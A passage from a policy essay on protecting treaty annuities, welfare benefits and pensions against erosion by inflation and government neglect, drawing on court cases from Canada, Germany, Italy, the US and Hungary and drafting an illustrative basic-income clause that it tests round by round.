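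The compensation covers past years, but the annuity also needs a new amount. Whitesand First Nation's *Robinson-Superior Treaty of 1850 Annuity Augmentation Claim* notes that the June 2025 hearings also dealt with whether the annuity should now exceed $4. That month, the Huron leaders invited both governments to negotiate future increases, according to Dokis First Nation's *The Robinson-Huron Treaty Litigation Fund*. They were still focused on those negotiations in November, as the Robinson Huron Treaty Litigation Fund's *Robinson Huron Treaty Chiefs and Trustees Will Not Appeal Legal Fees Decision* (2025) shows. Until someone sets a new amount, each year at $4 may add to another claim.

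### Five dollars under Treaty 8

In July 2026 the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in northern Alberta sued Canada over an annuity of $5 a person, which has not changed since its ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1899. The Canadian Press' *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (2026) cites an online calculator that puts the value of $5 in 1899 at roughly $200 today. Inflation averaging about 3 percent a year was enough to remove 97.5 percent of the payment's value. The First Nation wants the payment to provide meaningful help from now on and is not seeking damages for the past 127 years.

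This will probably be harder to win than the Robinson case, because Treaty 8 promises a fixed sum and has no clause about increasing it. The statement of claim says that nobody mentioned inflation during the negotiations. Chief Allan Adam argues that the signatories expected the benefits to keep their value, but the government can reply that it never agreed to protect them from rising prices. *Restoule* gives the First Nation some help. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada said that treaty rights "are not frozen at the date of signature" and that judges should resolve doubtful wording in favour of the Indigenous signatories. The court also said that judges cannot go beyond what the language realistically allows.

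A similar trial over Treaty 1 annuities ended on the day of the Superior ruling. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers on indexing the annuities, says the amounts will stay the same while work on the issue continues.

Even these claimants have advantages that most recipients lack. Canada's constitution protects treaty rights, so a legislature cannot simply repeal them, and the Supreme Court held that Ontario's time limits for lawsuits did not apply to the Robinson claims, despite a 126-year delay. A pensioner who sued late over an outdated payment would have no such protection.

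### Courts that ask for reasons

Courts elsewhere have also been more willing to check how a government reached an amount than to set one themselves. On February 9, 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the basic benefit for people without enough income. It derived a right to a minimum standard of living from the constitution's protection of human dignity and its commitment to a social state. The court objected to how legislators had calculated the payments, though it did not find them obviously too low. Legislators had deducted amounts for luxuries such as furs without checking whether poor people bought any, left out education, and set children's benefits as a percentage of an adult's without studying what children need. The court also rejected the rule for yearly increases, which followed pensions instead of living costs.

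Legislators had until the end of the year to produce a transparent calculation. The adult benefit then rose by €5, from €359 to €364 a month. Children's cash benefits stayed the same, though the government added help with school costs and activities. The new calculation left out alcohol and tobacco and, for single adults, used the spending of the poorest 15 percent of households instead of the poorest 20 percent. Both choices made the benefit lower than it would otherwise have been. In 2014 the court accepted the new amounts as still constitutional, but warned legislators to react quickly if prices jumped.

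The new index weighted prices at 70 percent and wages at 30 percent. It relied on past data, so in January 2022 the benefit rose by only €3, less than 1 percent, in a year when prices rose by about 7 percent. The government made one-off payments and then raised the benefit by nearly 12 percent in 2023. The duty to update the calculation prevented a long decline in the benefit's value, but the regular benefit still fell behind prices in 2022.

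The same principle made much more difference for asylum seekers. Their cash benefits had stayed at about €225 a month for a single adult since 1993, although the law told the government to adjust them when living costs required it. In 2012 the Constitutional Court found the benefits plainly inadequate and ordered a temporary increase of roughly half, without waiting for legislators. A sum left unchanged for nineteen years is hard to defend, whereas an honest calculation may change little if the old amount was nearly right.

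In judgment 70 of 2015, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down an explicit suspension of pension indexation. At the end of 2011, during the euro crisis, the government had cancelled the 2012 and 2013 increases for pensions above three times the minimum, or about €1,400 a month. This left the affected pensions almost 6 percent lower than they would have been. The court held that the government had referred to the financial situation without explaining why the need for savings outweighed pensioners' right to an adequate income.

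Full repayment would have cost about €18 billion. Within weeks the government issued a decree that paid back about €2 billion. It restored part of the increase to people with pensions just above the threshold, less to those with larger pensions, and nothing to anyone above six times the minimum. The court upheld the decree in 2017 because the government had balanced the interests involved and given its reasons. Pensioners therefore recovered roughly an eighth of the money after winning their case. The government may still hesitate to suspend indexation without an explanation, which gives future pensioners some protection.

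International law has a broader version of the same test. Countries that have joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights must work towards fully realising the rights to social security, health care and an adequate standard of living. The UN committee that oversees the covenant infers from this a duty not to go backwards. In its 2007 guidance on social security, it presumes that deliberate steps backwards are forbidden. A government that takes one must show that it considered alternatives, consulted the people affected and made full use of its available resources.

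The committee cannot enforce its conclusions. In 2016 it urged Britain to restore the link between benefits and the cost of living. Britain had just begun a four-year freeze on most working-age benefits, and the freeze lasted all four years. A government can also deny that neglect is a "deliberate" step. A drafter could adopt the committee's test in domestic law but apply it to any fall in delivered value, whatever its cause. A domestic court could then require the government to justify not updating a benefit.

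### Why neglect is hard to challenge

A lawsuit normally challenges an action. In Italy there was a decree to strike down, but in a case of policy drift the legislature may have done nothing. Hackett's *Litigating Policy Drift* explains why such cases are hard to win. Claimants have to identify who was responsible for the inaction, and a legislature has many members who may each have wanted a different update or none. They also need a baseline for what they should have received. Even a sympathetic judge may hesitate to order elected politicians to pass and fund a law.

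Claimants in the United States have similar trouble challenging an agency that neglects its work. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that judges can compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires. They cannot supervise how well it pursues a general goal.

American judges have had the same experience as claimants. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce their pay while they are in office. Congress left their salaries unchanged between 1969 and 1975 while prices rose by about half, and 140 federal judges sued but lost in *Atkins v. United States* (1977). The court held that the Constitution does not require Congress to make up for inflation, unless Congress is using inflation to attack the judiciary.

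In 1989 Congress passed a law that gave judges automatic pay increases, then blocked several. Judges sued again, and this time they won. In *Beer v. United States* (2012), the court held that Congress had reduced their pay by withholding increases it had already promised by formula. In 2014 the salary of a federal trial judge rose from $174,000 to $199,100. The constitutional protection was the same in both cases, but in the later one the judges could point to a formula and the dates on which Congress had not applied it.

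A drafter can create the same kind of evidence for other recipients. If the text requires a named minister to publish a new amount and the calculation behind it by March 1 every year, a missed deadline is a specific failure, and a judge can order the minister to act without designing a policy. If the text also provides for an indexed increase whenever the minister fails to act, recipients do not have to sue. If the Robinson clause had worked this way, the Crown would have had to go to court to avoid an increase.

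### When the allocator controls the judge

All of these remedies depend on the government obeying the court and leaving the court's powers alone. In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a 98 percent tax on public employees' severance payments, which applied to money people had already received. The governing party held two-thirds of parliament's seats, enough to amend the constitution. Within weeks it removed the court's power to review most budget and tax laws and passed the tax again.

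In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a dismissed Hungarian civil servant who had lost about half of her severance pay to tax. But an international court depends on governments to carry out its judgments, and a government can leave the treaty that set it up. A constitution can put some rights beyond amendment, as Germany's does for human dignity, the basis of its right to a minimum income. This stops a parliamentary majority from amending the guarantee, but a government could still weaken it by appointing loyal judges to interpret "dignity".

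If recipients cannot legally enforce an allocator's promises, they have to rely on other kinds of power, which may include votes or the ability to strike, refuse to pay taxes or make the country hard to govern. Iran's government, for example, dropped its plan to cut the cash transfer after widespread unrest.

Trammell and Ho consider how this might change if machines did nearly all the work. A strike by people whose labour nobody needs would not harm the allocator, so the worry is that transfers would depend on a fragile political balance. They reply that rich countries already support many people who do not work. But most of those countries are democracies in which workers pay for the transfers and expect to need them one day. It is less clear that owners of machines would be as willing to support people whose position they never expect to share.

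Oil-rich monarchies are a partial test of whether rulers will support people whose labour they do not need, because they get much of their income from oil and comparatively little from their citizens' work. They pay their citizens generously, but usually not their foreign workers. In 2011, when uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In 2020, after oil prices fell, it suspended a monthly cost-of-living allowance for public employees and tripled its sales tax. Rulers can therefore have reasons to support such people, but they decide how much to give and when to reduce it.

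### Owning the source of the money

Recipients are less exposed to such decisions if they control some of the capital that pays for the benefit. Trammell and Ho place proposals for sharing wealth on a spectrum by how much control over capital they would give people. A basic income gives recipients money but no say over where it comes from. A public fund such as Alaska's pays citizens part of the returns, but politicians control it. People who own shares directly can vote for directors and are entitled to any dividend the company declares.

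Another Alaskan arrangement, based on shared ownership, contrasts with the Robinson Treaties. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by transferring 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations. Alaska Natives received the shares and elect the directors. When a regional corporation earns money from minerals or timber, it must share 70 percent with the other regions. The corporations fought in court for years over what counted as revenue before settling the question in a long agreement. But the people entitled to the money were the owners, and did not have to wait for the government to decide it could afford to pay them.

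Ownership exposed Alaska Natives to a financial risk that an annuity would have left with the government. Several corporations lost so much money in their early years that they came close to bankruptcy. The settlement also extinguished Native claims to the rest of Alaska. Only people alive when the law passed received shares automatically. Many younger Alaska Natives therefore depend on inheriting shares or on their corporation's decision to issue more.

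People who need money may also sell their shares cheaply. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many quickly sold them for very little, and a few buyers gained control of valuable businesses. Congress had restricted sales of the Alaskan shares for twenty years, and later extended the restriction until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Such a restriction keeps control with the people it was meant for, but it also stops an owner from using the shares to pay for an emergency.

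A government strong enough to weaken the courts may also take property. Hungary's government limited the powers of its Constitutional Court and, in the same months, told about three million members of private pension funds that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state. About 97 percent did. The members legally owned their savings, but each had to decide alone, and staying would have been very costly.

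A drafter can make this kind of pressure harder to apply by having recipients hold the capital jointly, through a body they elect, so that a government must deal with all of them at once. Spreading the assets across several countries would also prevent any one government from reaching all the assets. But the people who run the body would have residual control over other people's income. To avoid merely replacing one allocator with another, the recipients would need the power to inspect the body's accounts and dismiss its directors.

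## A worked draft: writing a guarantee and testing it round by round

Suppose a legislature wants to guarantee everyone a basic income and starts with the sentence "Every adult receives $1,000 a month." The country has 10 million adults, so the guarantee costs $120 billion a year. In each round, an allocator that wants to spend less finds the cheapest way to comply, and the drafter changes the wording in response. The clause is an illustration, and no country has adopted it.

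### Round 1: an index

The allocator can save money by doing nothing. As in the earlier worked example, ten years of 3 percent inflation would reduce the payment's value to $744. The drafter therefore adds:

> The payment is $1,000 multiplied by the latest national all-items consumer price index and divided by the same index for January 2027. The Statistics Office compiles the index and names any successor.

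A guarantee that named only "the consumer price index" would be too vague, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes thousands of such indexes every month, according to Crawford and Stewart's *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index*. The bureau's guide, *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation*, recommends the national index because city indexes rest on smaller samples. A few loose words can be worth a lot of money. In the dispute over the Barnardo's pension scheme, the charity's reading of "replacement" would have reduced a £137 million deficit by £65–75 million, according to Gateley's *Third time still unlucky*.

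The text also needs a fallback for a month when no index appears. The terms of the US government's inflation-linked bonds, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), provide one:

missing index = last index × (last index ÷ index twelve months before it)^(1/12)

A government shutdown stopped American statisticians from collecting prices in October 2025. The formula gave a substitute index value of 325.604 for that month, and the U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* that it would keep this value even if the actual one was published later.

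By the tenth year, the indexed payment costs $41 billion a year more than a frozen one, only to keep its original value. The allocator can still underfund the statisticians who compile the index. For October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reused its April figures for rents, so the index showed no increase in rents that month. One month like that does little harm, but years of thin data could do more.

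An index of average prices can also miss recipients' own costs. In Australia, prices rose by about 2 percent in the six months to June 2026, while an index of living costs for pensioners and other benefit recipients rose by 3.2 percent, according to National Seniors Australia's *Largest Age Pension increase since 2023*. The age pension follows whichever rises more.

### Round 2: payment by default

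Nothing so far requires the allocator to find anybody. It can demand a long form every six months and stop paying whoever fails to return it. If 5 percent of adults drop out, it saves $6 billion a year. The next addition makes payment the default:

> The Treasury pays everyone on the population register without an application. It stops only after proving death or emigration to a tribunal.

American disability benefits have a weaker version of this rule. After a 1980 law required regular reviews, people lost benefits even though their health may not have changed. As Collins and Erfle describe in *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, Congress responded by requiring substantial evidence, for example that the person had recovered enough to work, before the agency could stop a benefit on medical grounds. It also let recipients choose to keep their payments until a judge had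 heard their appeal.

But the agency could still cut off people it could not find or who, without good cause, failed to cooperate with a review, so an unanswered letter could end a benefit. The agency also never clearly defined how much improvement was enough, and GAO found that state offices used different thresholds. Death and emigration are much easier to define than recovery, and the draft has no exception that allows a benefit to end because someone fails to reply.

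Paying by default means paying some people by mistake. In 2020 the American tax authority sent more than 160 million pandemic relief payments, worth nearly $270 billion. WNYC's *Nearly $1.4 Billion In Coronavirus Relief Payments Sent To Dead People* reports that almost 1.1 million of them, worth $1.4 billion, went to dead people. That was about 0.5 percent of the money. The authority had not checked death records for the first three batches. At the same error rate, the illustrative scheme would pay about $620 million a year by mistake, roughly a tenth of what eligible people would lose because of the forms.

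People missing from the register could still miss out. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* reports that some eligible Americans never received their pandemic payments. The draft therefore has to let unregistered people claim with reasonable proof of age and residence, although an unhelpful official may reject most proof as unreasonable.

### Round 3: a deadline with an automatic penalty

An allocator that must pay everyone can still pay late. The drafter sets a date and a price for missing it:

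> Payment is due on the first of every month. A late payment earns interest of 0.05 percent a day, with no claim needed, until the recipient can spend the money. General revenue covers every sum due without a further vote.

The daily rate is the one India set for its rural work guarantee. Several other features come from the American law on late payments to government suppliers, in the U.S. Code (2018). Under that law, agencies must pay interest whether or not the supplier asks for it, even if they are temporarily short of funds, and unpaid interest earns interest after 30 days. Its interest rate for the second half of 2026 is 4.75 percent a year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Prompt Payment*.

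Suppose the government can borrow at 4 percent and pays one month's $10 billion 30 days late:

| Penalty | Interest saved | Penalty paid | Result for the allocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33 million | $0 | Gains $33 million |
| American rate | $33 million | $40 million | Loses about $6 million |
| Indian rate, paid in full | $33 million | $150 million | Loses $117 million |
| Indian rate, enforced as in Karnataka | $33 million | About $20,000 | Gains $33 million |

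The last row uses the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Planning and Financial Management*, an audit of India's work guarantee in the state of Karnataka from 2019 to 2024. Auditors examined 389 attendance registers for which wages had come late. The software had missed the delay in 373 of them and recorded only about 1 percent of the compensation due. Across the state, officials then rejected 98 percent of the days of delay that the software did record. They usually said that workers had been paid on time and only the data entry was late, although the system cannot pay anyone until the data are entered. Workers received about 1 percent of the recorded compensation. The sample may not represent the whole state, but even if the software recorded much more of the compensation due, the penalty would still be far too small to matter.

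Under the American law, the period for payment starts only when the agency has a "proper invoice", and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Interest penalties* makes the penalty automatic only if nobody disputes the quantity or quality of what the supplier delivered. The draft avoids both problems, because a fixed date needs no invoice and there is no delivery to dispute. American agencies must also take the interest from the late programme's own budget, whereas the draft charges it to general revenue.

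The penalty costs taxpayers money whenever officials are slow. It also may not stop a minister who will accept a net cost of $117 million to move $10 billion into next year's budget.

### Round 4: money, or a service people can leave

The wording still doesn't say that the $1,000 has to be money. The allocator could hand out food parcels and hostel beds that it values at $1,000 but buys for $700, and save $36 billion a year. This could happen with good intentions too. Trammell and Ho include free public services, covering needs such as food and housing, among the proposals for supporting people after AI takes over most work. The drafter can allow services but give people a way out:

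> Payment is in legal tender. Anyone who accepts a service instead may leave it at any time for the full amount.

The allocator now gains nothing by driving people out of a bad service, because each person who leaves costs it the full $1,000. But the right to leave makes services more expensive to run. Suppose a hostel has 1,000 residents and costs $1 million a month, of which $400,000 goes on the building whether or not anyone lives there. If 300 residents leave, the hostel's costs fall by only $180,000, while the government pays those who left $300,000 in cash, so the total bill rises by 12 percent.

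Leaving is also of little use to someone with nowhere else to go. If the government owns most of the cheap flats in a town, it can raise the rents and take back much of the cash.

### Round 5: a share of average income

The allocator has another way to save without doing anything, which is to let everyone else get richer. Suppose national income per adult is $5,000 a month, so that the payment starts at 20 percent of it. After ten years of 5 percent real growth, average income is $8,144 in today's prices, and a payment that only follows prices is worth 12 percent of it. The drafter turns the payment into the larger of two amounts:

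> (a) the indexed $1,000; and (b) 20 percent of monthly national income per adult.

After those ten years, the second amount is $1,629 in today's prices, so the share adds $629 to each monthly payment and about $75 billion a year to the total cost. With real growth of 1.5 percent a year, it would add only $161 a month.

Australia uses a similar rule for some military pensions. The law sets a benchmark of 27.7 percent of men's average weekly earnings, and pensioners over 55 get the benchmark or the price-linked amount, whichever is higher. For July 2026, CSC, which administers the pensions, calculated a price-linked amount of A$28,884 a year and a benchmark of A$26,222. The benchmark therefore did not raise pensions that year, but it will if earnings outgrow prices for long enough.

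A 20 percent share costs about a fifth of national income however rich the country becomes. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) estimated that if the economy created no new jobs, AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income of 11 percent of GDP without extra taxes. The illustrative guarantee costs almost twice that share of the economy, so it would need more productive AI, a larger public share of the profits or ordinary taxes.

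Recipients also remain exposed to land prices, which a share of national income does not track.

### Round 6: a ban on defeating the purpose

The allocator now has to save on something the text does not list, as the derivation of floors predicts. It might charge each recipient an "account fee" of $30 a month, which would raise $3.6 billion a year. If the drafter bans account fees, it can introduce a card charge. The last addition bans the effect instead of the method:

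> No public body may take a measure whose main effect is to defeat this clause's purpose. A Reviewer, whom the Supreme Court appoints for one ten-year term, may suspend such measures and order repayment.

The American bond terms include a test of this kind. The government must replace the price index if a fundamental change to it is "materially adverse" to investors. But the Treasury secretary, who represents the debtor, decides whether that has happened, and the decision is final. The draft borrows the test for harm but gives the decision to someone else.

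The text also has to state its purpose. In *Barnardo's v Buckinghamshire and others* (2018), the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the words of the pension scheme than to the circumstances in which its drafters wrote them, because members had not negotiated the scheme, might have joined many years after it began and might not have easy access to a lawyer. The same is true of people who rely on a basic income, so a purpose that appears only in old speeches may not help them much.

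This patch makes government less predictable. A carbon tax, for example, raises heating bills but has another aim, and ministers may not know whether it is lawful until the Reviewer decides. If the Reviewer wrongly suspends a measure worth $2 billion a year for six months, the mistake costs $1 billion. A Reviewer who owes the job to loyal judges may instead never suspend anything.

### The clause after six rounds

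> 1. The purpose of this clause is to ensure that everyone can afford ordinary necessities. On the first of every month, the Treasury owes each resident aged 18 or over the larger of: (a) $1,000 × the latest national all-items consumer price index ÷ that index for January 2027; and (b) 20 percent of monthly national income per adult.
> 2. Only the Statistics Office may compile these figures or choose a replacement for them. If a figure is missing, the last one is carried forward at its average growth rate over the previous year.
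> 3. The Treasury pays everyone on the population register without an application, and anyone else who offers reasonable proof of age and residence. It may stop paying someone only after proving to a tribunal that the person has died or emigrated.
> 4. The Treasury adds interest of 0.05 percent a day to any late payment, without a claim, until the recipient can spend the money.
> 5. The Treasury pays in legal tender. Anyone who accepts a service instead may switch back to the full payment at any time.
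> 6. General revenue covers every sum due, without a further vote.
> 7. No public body may take a measure whose main effect is to defeat this clause's purpose. A Reviewer, whom the Supreme Court appoints for a single ten-year term, may suspend such measures and order repayment.

### What still gets through

The easiest remaining method is to take the money back through general taxation. A 10 percent tax on all income would cost someone who lives on the payment $100 a month. Its main effect is to raise revenue from everybody, so the Reviewer would probably allow it. A sales tax would work less well for the allocator, because it would raise prices, and the index would then raise the payment. Exempting the payment from income tax would help people with no other income, but the government could recover the money from everyone else by raising taxes on their wages.

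The government can also cut other support. If it ends a separate housing benefit of $300 a month because people now have a basic income, tenants still receive every dollar due under the clause but are $300 a month poorer. The Reviewer might block the cut if some of them could no longer afford a home, but the meaning of "ordinary necessities" is very open to dispute. The clause probably wouldn't prevent longer hospital queues or worse schools, since it doesn't guarantee health care or education. It probably wouldn't prevent a housing shortage that lets landlords collect much of each increase in the basic income, either.

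The clause protects a sum of money fairly well, but it protects the standard of living the money was meant to provide much less well. It also does nothing to stop a legislature that is willing to amend it openly.

### Monitoring the guarantee

The penalties and the Reviewer are of little use if nobody notices a problem, and the allocator's own figures may hide it. In *Provision of Interest on Delayed Wages to MGNREGA Workers* (2022), India's Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that 95.55 percent of payments that year had been "generated" within 15 days. In Karnataka, auditors found that only 63 percent of the year's wages had been paid within that time. The ministry's figure covers the whole country and the auditors' covers one state, but the ministry's also counts payment orders rather than money received.

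A schedule to the clause could therefore list what outsiders measure and what must happen when a figure crosses a threshold. The thresholds here are judgments and must allow for error. If the true take-up is 97 percent, a random survey of 10,000 adults will usually come within about 0.3 percentage points of it, but a survey of 1,000 may be off by more than a point. The first four rows check the terms of the value formula that apply to cash, the fifth protects the index, and the last two are meant to detect losses that the formula could miss.

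| Indicator | Source independent of the allocator | Threshold | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment as a share of the amount due under the clause | National auditor's own calculation | Below 100 percent | The Treasury pays the difference the next month, with the daily penalty |
| Gap between the official price index and a second one | University that collects prices online | More than 2 percentage points in a year | Payments follow the higher index until an expert panel reports |
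| Share of adults who receive the payment | Research institute's household survey | Below 97 percent | The Treasury searches tax and health records and pays everyone it finds, with arrears |
| Share of the money that recipients can spend on the due date | Banks' dated records | Below 99 percent in any month | The daily penalty doubles until the share recovers |
| Share of planned prices that statisticians collect | National auditor | Below 95 percent for three months | General revenue restores the Statistics Office's budget to its previous real level |
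| Share of a service's users who leave it for cash | Banks' payment records | Above 25 percent in a year | New recipients get cash unless they ask for the service |
| What the poorest fifth can buy after taxes, fees and changes to other benefits | Research institute's household survey | 3 percent lower than a year earlier | The Reviewer opens an inquiry, and new fees and benefit cuts stop until it ends |
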